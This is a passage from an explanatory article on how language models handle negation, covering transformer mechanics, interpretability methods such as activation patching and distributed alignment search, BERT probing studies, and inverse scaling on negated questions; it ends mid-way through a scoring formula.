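# How language models process negation internally

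## What does a language model have to do when it reads "not"?

*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) defines negation as the reversal of a proposition's truth value. For example, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true, so "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" is false. English marks negation with words such as "not", "never" and "no", or with affixes such as "un-". These words and affixes are called negation cues.

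Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, handle negation unevenly. They often give the same answer to a sentence and to its negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) reports completions such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird" from models whose weights are public. Yet the activations inside these models, the numbers they compute on the way to an answer, do change when "not" is added to a sentence. It is much harder to establish whether a model that processes a denied claim also represents that claim as false, or only detects that the text differs from a fact it has stored. Understanding the experiments on that question requires some knowledge of how a model gets from text to a predicted word.

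### From text to a predicted word

A language model breaks its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next position. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 1 to every logit changes nothing. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and one whose logit is 4 higher is about 55 times as probable.

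"The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of Spain is not" form a prompt pair, an original prompt and a negated counterpart that differs only in the cue, "not". "Madrid" is the original answer, which is correct without the cue. "Paris" can serve as an alternative answer, which is acceptable with it. Many other continuations of the negated prompt are also acceptable, such as "on the coast", so comparing "Madrid" with "Paris" covers only a small part of what the model predicts.

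Most current language models are transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model has learned for that vocabulary item, and every layer adds its output to it. Write E for the embedding, A for the output of an attention layer and M for the output of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer that follows. The vector at the end of a model with n layers is then

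h = E + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + … + (Aₙ + Mₙ)

At the last token of the prompt, the model rescales this vector and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix to get the logits. Apart from the rescaling, this step is linear, so each term of the sum adds one amount to the logit of "Madrid" and another to the logit of "Paris".

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. In Elhage and colleagues' account, a head moves information from one position to another. One computation sets how much weight each earlier position gets, and a separate one determines what the head copies from there. The token "is" at the end of "The capital of Spain is" contains no information about Spain, so heads have to bring that information to the final position. An MLP layer does not move information between positions. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream at a given position, applies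 a non-linear function, and adds a fixed vector to the stream there in proportion to the result.

In the Spain pair, the negated prompt ends with the cue, and attention heads have to move the rest of the information to that position. In "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", the cue comes several tokens before the end, so the heads have to move its information to the final position too.

### Why "not" is not one more piece of evidence

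Adding up separate contributions works well for recalling facts. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied how models complete prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly using Pythia-2.8b, an open model from 2023. They found several mechanisms that independently make "Italy" more likely. Some heads attend to "Colosseum" and boost words connected with it, such as "Rome" and "Italy". Other heads attend to "country" and boost the names of many countries, regardless of the landmark, and the MLP layers do much the same. "Italy" comes out highest because it gets both kinds of boost, so no single mechanism has to determine the answer.

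Their toy example tests whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit gives "true" a point if the number is divisible by 2, and a separate circuit gives it a point if the number is divisible by 3. A fixed penalty of 1.5 points ensures that only numbers with both points come out as true. Addition can therefore handle a conjunction, but it can't reverse an answer, which "not" requires.

A language model has to combine "not" with what it negates, because "not" can't have the same effect on the next word in every prompt. Suppose that "not" added one fixed amount to the logit of "Madrid" and another to the logit of "Paris", regardless of the country in the prompt. After "The capital of Spain is not", the logit of "Madrid" should fall relative to that of "Paris", so "not" must add less to "Madrid". After "The capital of France is not", the reverse should happen, so "not" must add less to "Paris".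 No two numbers satisfy both conditions. Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that "not" gives no information of its own about the next word because it can attach to any concept, whereas "Colosseum" and "country" each support "Italy".

The residual stream is still a sum, but at least one term in it must depend on the cue and the negated phrase together. Very shallow networks represent such dependence poorly, even outside negation. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with a single attention layer and no MLP layers. They found that a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because it has no flexible way to represent how three words interact. In deeper models, an early head can write information about "not" into the stream at "amphibian", and later layers can then compute from both.

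Some of the attention heads that Chughtai and colleagues describe extract a fact about the subject even when the prompt is about something else. For example, given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a head still raises the score of "basketball". A head that copies "Madrid" from "Spain" regardless of the rest of the prompt would presumably still do so after "not", and some other component would have to stop it or outweigh it.

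Zhou and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a model might combine the cue with its object. Under suppression, the model makes words that fit the category (animals) more likely, then makes those related to the negated concept (amphibians) less likely. Under construction, it first builds a representation of "not an amphibian", which then makes suitable words such as "mammal" more likely. The hypotheses differ in whether the model represents the negated phrase as a whole.

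### Three tasks that share a name

Researchers have tested "negation" with tasks that require quite different things of a model. One is denying a proposition, as in "A robin is not a tree". Such a sentence rules out one thing about robins and conveys little else. The prompt "A robin is not a" has a huge number of correct completions and a few wrong ones, mainly "bird", so a model could do well just by making that word less likely.

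A model has to do more when it must pick an answer from a complement. The answer to "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" has to be an animal but not an amphibian. "Frog" is therefore wrong, and so is "tree", which is not an amphibian but is not an animal either. Zhou and colleagues built their data in this form, putting each of 162 questions into four templates to make 648 prompt pairs. They found that models construct something for "not Y" in prompts where the category limits the possible answers. This may not hold for bare denials such as "not a tree", which rule out very little.

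In a judgement task, the model receives a complete sentence, which may contain a negation, and must return a verdict rather than fill a gap. It may have to judge the sentence against facts about the world, as with "Madrid is not the capital of Spain", or against another text. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) uses the second kind of task. Given "John did not visit PlaceA", the claim "John visited PlaceA" is false, and the claim "John visited PlaceB" is undetermined. The model has to check whether the two sentences describe the same event and whether they have the same polarity, meaning that both affirm it or both deny it. Stored facts about the world don't help here, and noticing a "not" isn't enough, because the claim is true if both sentences negate the same event.

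### A shift, a win and a falsehood

Even within one task, "the model handles negation" can mean several things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "Madrid" a logit of 9 and "Paris" a logit of 5 after "The capital of Spain is", but logits of 7 and 6 after "The capital of Spain is not". The gap falls from 4 to 1, so "Madrid" goes from about 55 times as likely as "Paris" to less than three times as likely. The output has shifted a long way in the right direction, but the model still answers "Madrid".

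Zhou and colleagues measure the two separately. Sensitivity is the share of prompt pairs in which the negation moves the gap between the two answers in the right direction, regardless of which answer scores higher. Negative accuracy is the share of negated prompts on which the right answer scores above the original answer. The invented model succeeds on sensitivity but fails on negative accuracy, as real models often do. Both measures compare only two words, so a third word could outscore both without affecting either result.

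Neither measure tests whether the model also represents the denied claim as false. A model might answer "Paris" because some component lowers the logit of whatever city stands out in the prompt, without any internal state that marks "Madrid is the capital of Spain" as untrue. Testing for such a state first requires resolving an ambiguity, because a negated sentence can itself be true or false.

| Sentence | The claim without "not" | The sentence as a whole |
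|---|---|---|
| Madrid is the capital of Spain | true | true |
| Paris is the capital of Spain | false | false |
| Madrid is not the capital of Spain | true | false |
| Paris is not the capital of Spain | false | true |

In the two negated rows, "the denied claim is false" and "the sentence is false" have opposite truth values. An experimenter who compares only "Paris is the capital of Spain" with "Paris is not the capital of Spain" changes both polarity and truth, so a difference between the activations could reflect either. Adding the Madrid sentences makes it possible to tell the two effects apart, because there "not" turns a true sentence into a false one. Any search for a truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate, therefore needs all four rows.

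In the third row, the text also conflicts with stored knowledge. A model that relied on the sentence "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" would represent the claim that Madrid is the capital as false, while one that relied on what it learned in training would represent the claim as true and the sentence as an error. Invented events, such as those involving John and PlaceA, cannot create this conflict. They are therefore useful for studying what a model does with a text, but they cannot show how it handles a text that contradicts its stored knowledge.

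### Five methods for looking inside

A shift or a win can be measured from a model's outputs alone. To find out what causes either, or whether the model represents anything as false, researchers in mechanistic interpretability (which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks) work directly with the model's activations.

Ablation switches off a component, such as one attention head, to see what the model loses or gains without it. The simplest version replaces the component's output with zeros, and another replaces it with the component's average output over many prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for the network. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the objection that both take the model too far from activations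 it could have. Zhou and colleagues use a milder form, restricting a head so that the current token can attend only to itself and the first token. In the six models they examined, 64 to 80 per cent of the attention from the final position already went to those two tokens. Ablation can show that an answer depends on a component, but not what the component contributes. It can also understate the dependence, because some heads act as backups when others fail. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

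Activation patching replaces an internal activation with the one from another prompt. A researcher runs the model on "The capital of Spain is not", saves the output of one layer, and then runs "The capital of Spain is" with the saved output in place of the usual one. If "Madrid" becomes less likely, that output is sufficient to carry some of the effect of "not". Patching in the other direction, from the original prompt into the negated one, tests whether the output is necessary for the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are asymmetric. If a behaviour needs two components together, breaking either one destroys it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If the two components are redundant, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, but breaking only one has no effect. Patching also finds only what differs between the prompts, so with the Spain pair it can locate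 components that respond to "not" but will miss those that retrieve "Madrid" in both cases.

Both methods usually score their results by the gap between two logits, which can improve because the right answer's logit rises or because the wrong one's falls. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that an intervention that simply damages the model will flatten its predictions and so lower the logit of whichever word ranked highest. On a negated prompt that word is often the original answer, so the damage looks like better handling of "not". It helps to check each logit separately and to confirm that the model still answers the original prompts correctly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, recommends relying on a pattern of results rather than any single one: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect holds on examples that weren't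 used to find it.

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to a vector from the middle of the computation and lists the words whose scores the vector would raise or lower most. Chughtai and colleagues applied it to single components, and to the part of a head's output that comes from one group of tokens, which let them distinguish heads that draw on the landmark from heads that draw on "country". The lens shows only direct effects on the output, so if a head works by changing what a later MLP layer computes, its output may look like noise. Negation is also hard to identify this way because many answers are compatible with it. "Not an amphibian" fits every animal outside one class, so "mammal" among the promoted words is weak evidence of negation unless the same component promotes it less on the original prompt.

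A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rebuild an activation x as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large stock:

x ≈ α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + α₃f₃ + …

where nearly all of the weights α are zero for any given input. Each f is a feature. The gain is economy: an MLP layer in a modern model has more than 10,000 neurons, and according to Zhou and colleagues an SAE can reduce what a researcher must inspect to fewer than 100 active features. Whether those features mean anything to a person is another matter. The same team went through roughly 20 prompts by hand, with about 50 features for each, and found 13 features that they could interpret, spread over 8 of the prompts. In the remaining cases the features made no sense, or the effect sat in the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to rebuild. A feature that is active on negated text also need not influence the output.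 Nguyen and colleagues therefore intervene: they add a feature's vector to the stream while the model translates a sentence, or subtract it, and check whether a negation appears in the translation or vanishes from it.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from a hypothesis about a variable, for instance that the model keeps track of whether a claim affirms or denies an event. It then looks for a subspace, a set of directions within an activation, that behaves as this variable should. The search needs a base prompt and a source prompt in which the variable has a chosen value. With b for the base activation, s for the source activation, and B for a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace, the swap that Doan and colleagues use is

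b′ = b + BBᵀ(s − b)

The bracket is the difference between the two activations. Multiplying it by BBᵀ projects it onto the subspace, so b′ matches the source prompt's activation within the subspace and the base prompt's activation everywhere else. The search adjusts B, keeping the model's weights fixed, until the model's output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new swaps that produce the predicted output.

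A high score shows that the subspace can steer the output, but not which variable it holds. For example, suppose the text and the claim in the base prompt both affirm that John visited PlaceA, so the verdict is "true", while in the source prompt only the claim has a "not", so the verdict is "false". If a swap turns "true" into "false", it may have copied either the polarity of the claim or just the verdict. A source prompt with "not" in both sentences can distinguish the two. Its verdict is "true", so copying the verdict would leave the answer unchanged, while copying the claim's polarity would still flip it. Doan and colleagues run controls of this kind and report the worst score among them instead of the average. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, gives an earlier example of the problem. It reports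 a perfect alignment with a variable for entailment between words, but on closer inspection the aligned representation broke down into representations of the words' identities.

Swaps can also produce activations that the model would never have on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If natural activations fill a circle of radius r around the origin, the points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge, but a patch that combines the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other produces (r, r), well outside the circle. They found such departures in practice with DAS, SAE reconstructions and patching along an average difference. Many are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Others could activate a pathway that ordinary text never uses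 and that happens to yield the predicted answer.

How often that happens is uncertain. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted dormant pathways in four models and trained DAS on those models. For the three kinds of planted pathway visible in the activity of single neurons, 81 to 100 per cent of successful swaps on a pronoun-gender task ran mainly through the planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions showed signs of a comparable detour. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure reached about 30 per cent on verb agreement, but only with a version of DAS barred from the directions where the genuine signal was likely to be. The detector is unreliable when every neuron stays within its normal range, so the low figures don't rule out more frequent detours, and none of the tasks involved negation.

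## Why did early models complete sentences the same way with and without "not"?

Research on how language models treat "not" began by examining their outputs. Two studies in 2019 tested whether adding a negation to a sentence with a gap changed how models filled the gap. Both tested BERT, a transformer that learns to predict missing words from the text on both sides, and so makes its prediction at the gap itself. BERT came in two sizes, BERT-base with 110 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and BERT-large with 340 million.

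### Robins, birds and trees

*What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) took its test sentences from experiments on human readers. Its negation set, NEG-88, has 72 simple items built from the noun lists of a 1983 experiment by Fischler and colleagues. Each of 18 subjects, such as "robin", appears in an affirmative and a negated sentence, and each sentence can end with the subject's category ("bird") or an unrelated one ("tree"). The other 16 items come from *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle* (Nieuwland and Kuperberg, 2008), which used some sentences that people would naturally say and others that they wouldn't. The published version of Ettinger's paper (2020) counts every combination of sentence and ending in this second group, which raises it to 64 items, and calls the whole set NEG-136, but the results are the same.

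"A robin is a ___" has an expected answer, so Ettinger could check whether BERT predicted it. The correct category was always among BERT's top five words. It ranked first in only 39 per cent of cases for BERT-base and 44 per cent for BERT-large, but in all the other cases the top word repeated the subject, as in "A daisy is a daisy", which is true but doesn't name the category. Negated sentences have too many correct endings for this check, so Ettinger counted how often BERT gave a prepared true ending a higher probability than a prepared false one.

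Both sizes of BERT preferred the true ending in 100 per cent of the affirmative sentences and in 0 per cent of the negated ones. BERT-large's top words for "A robin is not a ___" were "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly". The percentages show only which ending BERT preferred, so "not" may still have made "bird" less likely. BERT did respond to the article before the gap, almost always proposing words that begin with a consonant after "a" and with a vowel after "an".

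BERT did much better on more natural negated sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___", than on less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very ___". BERT-large preferred the true ending in all of the natural sentences and BERT-base in 87.5 per cent of them, while both scored zero on the less natural ones. These samples are tiny, apparently eight comparisons for each figure. The longer lists of predictions are also less impressive than the scores. BERT-large proposed both "easy" and "difficult" to complete the sentence about quitting, and it proposed "romantic" for a fast-food dinner on a first date whether the sentence had "is" or "isn't". Ettinger suspected that BERT had seen more statements like the natural ones in training. A model that learns to predict words will use whatever cues predict them best, and "not" often gives little information about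 which word comes next.

### Facts with a "not" inserted

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested the same thing on a much larger scale. They started from LAMA, a collection of fill-in-the-gap questions that Petroni and colleagues made to test which facts a model can recall. Most of the questions come from templates such as "X was born in Y", where X is replaced with a real person and Y with a gap. Kassner and Schütze negated each template by hand, or each question if it had no template. Of the sentences about everyday facts, they used only those that were easy to negate, about a quarter. This gave 42,867 negated questions, such as "The theory of relativity was not developed by ___".

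Two measures compare each model's answers to the original and negated questions. Rank correlation measures how similarly the model orders candidate words for the two questions, with 1 meaning identical orders. Top-answer overlap is the share of pairs in which the model's first choice stays the same. The table covers three of the eight subsets: many-to-one facts, in which several subjects can share an answer; one-to-one facts, such as capitals; and everyday facts, such as "Birds can fly". ELMo is an older, non-transformer model, and Transformer-XL is a transformer that reads from left to right.

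| Model | Many-to-one: correlation | Overlap (%) | One-to-one: correlation | Overlap (%) | Everyday: correlation | Overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | 0.91 | 46.6 | 0.90 | 88.7 | 0.91 | 32.0 |
| ELMo (original) | 0.96 | 78.6 | 0.95 | 28.6 | 0.97 | 63.5 |
| ELMo (5.5B) | 0.96 | 89.4 | 0.93 | 56.5 | 0.96 | 53.5 |
| BERT-base | 0.87 | 52.1 | 0.72 | 35.7 | 0.90 | 34.9 |
| BERT-large | 0.85 | 45.0 | 0.47 | 22.7 | 0.89 | 31.3 |

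A high rank correlation is not very informative by itself, since most of the vocabulary fits neither sentence and ranks near the bottom for both. After a reviewer raised this concern, Kassner and Schütze tried changing the subject instead of adding "not", for example from "Einstein born in ___" to "Newton born in ___". In all but two of the subsets, this changed BERT-large's ranking significantly more than negation did.

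In each subset in the table, BERT-large changed its first answer in more than half of the pairs, so the usual summary of this study, that models ignore "not", is more extreme than the overlap figures. The figures don't show whether the new answers were right. Some changes were improvements, as when BERT-large named Toyota as the owner of Lexus but Ferrari when the question had a "not". For "The capital of X is not ___", top answers included "listed" and "known", which fit the sentence. For dates of birth, the first answer almost always changed, but only because "not born in" followed by a date is so rare that the predictions were often nonsense. The model plainly failed on other pairs, such as "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___", where it answered "fly" to both and was slightly more confident with "cannot".

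A second experiment suggests that the problem extends beyond negation. Kassner and Schütze took questions that BERT-large had answered correctly and put a misleading word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". A person would ignore the extra word, but BERT-large answered "talk". The more plausible the word was as an answer, the more errors it caused. On the many-to-one facts, a random word made BERT-large lose 22 per cent of its correct answers. The loss was 48 per cent with a word that answered another question of the same kind, and 60 per cent with a word that BERT-large itself had ranked highly, though well below the right answer. Putting 20 neutral sentences such as "Good to know" between the misleading word and the question reduced the 60 per cent loss only to 41 per cent. Kassner and Schütze concluded that models mostly fill gaps with words that tend to occur alongside the subject,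 and largely do not learn what negation means.

### A small world with as many denials as assertions

One possible explanation is that negated sentences are much rarer than affirmative ones in ordinary text. To test this, Kassner and Schütze trained a BERT-base model from scratch on an artificial language with equal numbers of each. The language had 200 subjects in ten groups, and 20 adjectives in ten pairs of opposites. They invented facts that determined which adjective in each pair applied to each group. If subject x was good, for example, "x is good" and "x is not bad" were both true.

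The training text contained all the true sentences, affirmative and negative, for 70 per cent of the subjects. For each of the others, it contained only the affirmative sentences or only the negative ones, and the researchers kept the omitted sentences for testing. A model that had learned how "not" works in this language could infer the omitted sentences. For example, it could infer "x is not bad" from "x is good" because it had seen both sentences for other subjects in the same group.

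BERT correctly completed about 90 per cent of the sentences from its training text, with or without "not", but it did not generalise to sentences left out of that text. The paper's main table gives an accuracy of 0.2 on these, while its appendix gives about 0.5, which is chance because half of the adjectives fit any given sentence. A score of 0.5 would mean that BERT was guessing, while 0.2 would mean that it was usually wrong, perhaps because it reused the adjectives it had learned for the same subject with the opposite polarity. Either way, BERT had memorised negated sentences without learning a rule that connected them to affirmative ones.

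When Kassner and Schütze then trained BERT to label sentences in this language as true or false, it reached 100 per cent accuracy on sentences it hadn't seen. The architecture could therefore learn the rule when the training task depended on it. Rarity alone can't explain the earlier failure, since negated sentences made up half of the training text. But the language had only 349 tokens in its vocabulary, and ordinary text uses "not" in far more varied contexts.

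### Does the same answer show a lack of understanding?

Ettinger's 0 per cent and Kassner and Schütze's overlaps describe what the models predicted. They show a failure to understand "not" only if someone who understood it would predict something different.

Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) argue in *Context Matters* that these completions are not obviously mistakes. People rarely deny something that nobody has assumed, so hardly anyone would write "A robin is not a tree", even though it is true. "Birds cannot fly" is false as a general statement, but someone looking at an ostrich might say it as shorthand, and it could appear in a multiple-choice exam or as a joke about something impossible. "Birds cannot breastfeed" is true, but people seldom have a reason to say it. A model that predicts text well might therefore give "fly" a higher probability than "breastfeed", which a test that scores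 truth would count as a mistake.

This defence works better for some answers than for others. BERT-large's top prediction for "A hammer is not a ___" was "hammer", although few texts probably continue that way. The defence also doesn't apply to the artificial language, where every true denial was as likely as any true assertion and BERT still failed to generalise.

Human readers show a similar pattern, which is another reason for caution. Fischler and colleagues recorded the N400, a brain response that appears about 400 milliseconds after a word and varies with how well the word fits its context. Ettinger reports that the response indicated people expected "bird" more than "tree" after both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a". Readers' early expectations, like BERT's predictions, followed the association between robins and birds, even though people know what "not" means. Ettinger chose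 this test because the pattern suggested it would be hard for a model that doesn't use all the information in the sentence.

Nieuwland and Kuperberg suspected that such experiments had confused whether a sentence is true with whether it is natural to say. One of their example sentences says that, because of the war, travel in Baghdad "isn't very safe" (true) or "isn't very dangerous" (false). The negation is natural here because a traveller might well wonder about safety. With negation of this kind, "not" did affect the N400.

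Researchers still disagree about why. *Processing sentences with sentential and prefixal negation* (2020) describes two accounts. In the two-step model, a reader first represents the situation without the negation and only then applies the "not". In the pragmatic view, the reader can use "not" at once if the context makes it natural. However, readers may not use "not" at once even when it is useful. *Informative Use of Negation* reports that "not" did not affect the N400 even in a word-learning game where players could learn from the negation that they had guessed wrong.

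The human results show that a system can understand "not" and still have expectations that follow association, so a prediction of "bird" is weak evidence that a model has no grasp of negation. BERT's errors are still errors, because the N400 is an early response that people can correct for when they have time to think, whereas the word BERT predicts is the end result of its computation. The human results also fit with BERT's success on the natural sentences from Nieuwland and Kuperberg, although familiar phrases such as "isn't very easy" could explain that success without any grasp of negation.

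### Sentences that supply their own context

A better test would make one answer clearly wrong without relying on facts the model has stored. Gubelmann and Handschuh wrote pairs of sentences such as "Jessica is an architect who doesn't like to sail. However, she does like to ___". Almost any verb except "sail" fits. In the affirmative version, Jessica "tries to sail as often as possible", and repeating the verb is fine. They measured how often the model repeated the verb.

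They also chose wrong answers that the model already ranked highly. For each name and profession, they asked the model to complete a sentence like "Jessica is a printer and she likes to ___", and used its first choice, or its 50th, 100th or 200th, as the verb for what Jessica dislikes. With 200 first names, 91 professions and 43 templates, this produced about 12 million sentences.

The best model repeated the verb in about 8 per cent of cases after a negation and about 52 per cent after an affirmative sentence. Even when the verb was the model's own first choice, the model repeated it in only 14 per cent of the negated cases. This model was a version of RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT with improved training. It had apparently been trained further on 315,000 sentences from Wikipedia, so the figures don't show what RoBERTa had learned without that extra training. All the other models in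 the comparison except DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, were sensitive to negation. XLNet-large without further training produced too much nonsense to be scored fairly.

A model could get these results by avoiding any verb that had just appeared after "doesn't". Gubelmann and Handschuh tested this by changing the person, as in "Unlike him, Cleopatra does like to ___". The natural answer is now to repeat the verb, which the RoBERTa models did about 86 per cent of the time. The models were evidently tracking who disliked what, or at least responding to "unlike" and the new name. Gubelmann and Handschuh concluded that their best model understands negation, and that the earlier studies had mostly measured how models handle missing context.

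Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, found that the test's affirmative and negated versions differed in more than negation. They had different main verbs ("tries to" and "doesn't like to"), and some began their second sentences with "So" or "However", which gives the answer away. Words meant only for emphasis also had large effects. In their partial replication, BERT-large repeated the forbidden verb in 3 per cent of cases when the second sentence was "She likes to ___", but in 74 per cent when it was "She really likes to ___". With "She does like to ___", RoBERTa-large failed to repeat the verb in 68 per cent of the affirmative examples. When a model leaves the verb out even without a negation, its leaving the verb out after one isn't evidence that the negation had any effect.

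Kletz and colleagues rebuilt the test around one pattern, "Jessica is an architect who likes to sail. She is happy to ___". For each model, they kept only the verbs it repeated in the blank, so the repetition rate started at 100 per cent. They then added a negation to the first sentence, the second or both, and changed nothing else. One negation rules out the verb, so repetition should fall, but with two the verb fits again. As a further control, they added "very" before "happy", which shouldn't affect repetition. The table shows how many percentage points the repetition rate fell.

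| Change to the original pair | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" in the first sentence | 1.2 | 16.5 | 66.9 | 82.8 |
| "not" in the second sentence | 3.6 | 44.7 | 27.7 | 64.7 |
| "not" in both | 1.5 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 43.5 |
| "very" in the second sentence | 25.5 | 42.9 | 23.3 | 26.0 |

BERT-base responded much more to "very" than to "not". Without the controls, BERT-large would have looked fairly sensitive to "not", but "very" in the same place had almost the same effect. RoBERTa-base's results were mixed, and the paper's running text gives lower figures for it than the table does. Only RoBERTa-large showed roughly the pattern that Kletz and colleagues were looking for, but it still predicted the forbidden verb in 17 per cent of cases when the first sentence was negated and 35 per cent when the second was. Its drop of 43.5 points with two negations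 was also larger than ideal, though a different verb is not an error there.

RoBERTa-large also passed a check of whether it tracked whose likes and dislikes were being described. A negation in the first sentence reduced repetition by 64 points when the second sentence used the same name, but by only 2 points when it named someone else of the same gender. The second reduction should be small, because one person's dislikes are not evidence of another's. For RoBERTa-base, the reductions were 13 and 3 points, and 13 is too small to show that it had used the negation.

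These results cast doubt on the claim that all masked models (models that, like BERT, learn to fill gaps) ignored "not", but they don't show that such models generally understood it. The test works only with gap-filling models, so it doesn't cover models that write text from left to right. Current left-to-right models still make errors with negation, at rates that vary greatly between tasks.

### What the outputs left open

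Jessica's taste for sailing is invented, so no stored fact contradicts the negated sentence, whereas the fact that a robin is a bird appears many times in a model's training text. Gubelmann and Handschuh's results would make sense if models can process "not" but a well-learned association often outweighs it, a possibility Kletz and colleagues also mention. Zhou and colleagues likewise take the unresolved dispute as a hint that competing mechanisms operate inside the models. But the tests also differed in their sentence forms, their scoring and partly in their models, so comparing them can't establish the cause.

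Early studies of activations found some evidence that models process negation, but it was limited. Kletz and colleagues cite Celikkanat and colleagues (2020), who found traces of negation in a model's vectors for the negated verb, its subject and its object, so information about "not" did reach other words in the sentence. An earlier study by Kletz and colleagues found stronger traces at words that the negation applies to than at other words, even after accounting for distance. However, Gubelmann and Handschuh cite a 2019 study by Kovaleva and colleagues that looked for BERT attention heads dedicated to negation and found none. A trace that researchers can detect may also have no influence on the model's answer.

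A model could complete "A robin is not a ___" with "bird" for several reasons. Information about "not" may never have reached the position where the model predicts the missing word. It may have arrived there, but without being combined with what the model knows about robins. Or the model may have combined the two and lowered the score of "bird", only for other components to raise it again. These three cases should give different results when a researcher patches in activations from the affirmative sentence or switches off the components that favour "bird".

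## Why did larger models do worse on negated questions?

By 2022 the largest language models had hundreds of billions of parameters, far more than BERT-large. The bigger models in a series beat the smaller ones on most tests, but they often did worse on negated questions. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023, *Inverse Scaling*) call it inverse scaling when performance on a task falls as models get better at predicting text.

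### Beagles, dogs and pigeons

McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. They received 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes, including one to Zhengping Zhou and Yuhui Zhang for NeQA. Zhou and Zhang took questions from OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test, kept those that contained "is", and put "not" after it. This swaps the right and wrong answers. One question asks what a beagle is not a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. The contest version has 300 questions with two options each, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. People who checked a sample agreed with the answer key 98 per cent of the time.

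Small models scored close to 50 per cent. In many series, including GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and all the Anthropic models, accuracy fell below that level once training used more than about 10²² arithmetic operations. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) estimates that training the GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters took roughly that many. McKenzie and colleagues also tested an Anthropic series at 15 points during training. At every model size, accuracy on NeQA declined as training went on, so the problem wasn't only the number of parameters.

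A model that had learned nothing about beagles would choose "dog" about half the time and score about 50 per cent. The larger models scored well below that, evidently because they had learned the answer to the original question and still gave it when the question was negated.

Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, found a similar decline when they negated the instructions instead of the questions, for example by replacing "correct" with "incorrect" or "natural" with "unnatural". They tested GPT-3 and Meta's OPT series, in sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 items from each of nine datasets. Larger models did better with the original instructions and worse with the negated ones, so the average of the two scores stayed at about 50 per cent. A model that ignored the changed word would average exactly 50 per cent, because it would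 get every item right under one instruction and wrong under the other.

Three 13-year-olds who tried a sample of the tasks beat the best method by 31.3 percentage points on average. Models given extra training to follow instructions also got worse with size. Fine-tuning on negated instructions improved performance on those instructions but reduced it on the original ones, which again left the average near 50. Jang and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that large models fit affirmative text so well that they would treat a rare negation as a grammatical error. They expected the problem to be especially hard to fix in large models.

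Wei and colleagues soon ran NeQA on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Accuracy was 43.7 per cent with 1 billion parameters, 46.3 with 8 billion, 29.0 with 62 billion and 40.0 with 540 billion. Wei and colleagues call a curve that falls and then rises U-shaped. With 300 questions, each score has a sampling error of about 3 points, so the rise from 29 to 40 is probably real. But the largest model still did worse than guessing and no better than the smallest.

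### Knowing the answer and reversing it

Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, explain these curves by splitting NeQA into two skills: answering the original question and applying the negation. In an appendix they combine the two in a formula. Let a be the probability that a model would answer the original question correctly, and n the probability that it reverses its answer because of the negation. With two options, the model can be right in two ways. It can know the original answer and reverse it, or it can be wrong about the original answer and fail to reverse it. If the two skills are independent, then

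score = an + (1 − a)(1 − n)

A model that rarely applies the negation might have n = 0.1 (an invented value). If a is 0.6, it scores 0.06 + 0.36 = 0.42. If a rises to 0.9, it scores 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. The second model scores much lower despite knowing much more, because it makes far fewer of the errors that gave the first model correct answers by luck. If n also rises to 0.9, the score is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.

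Rearranging the formula shows when knowledge hurts:

score = (1 − n) + a(2n − 1)

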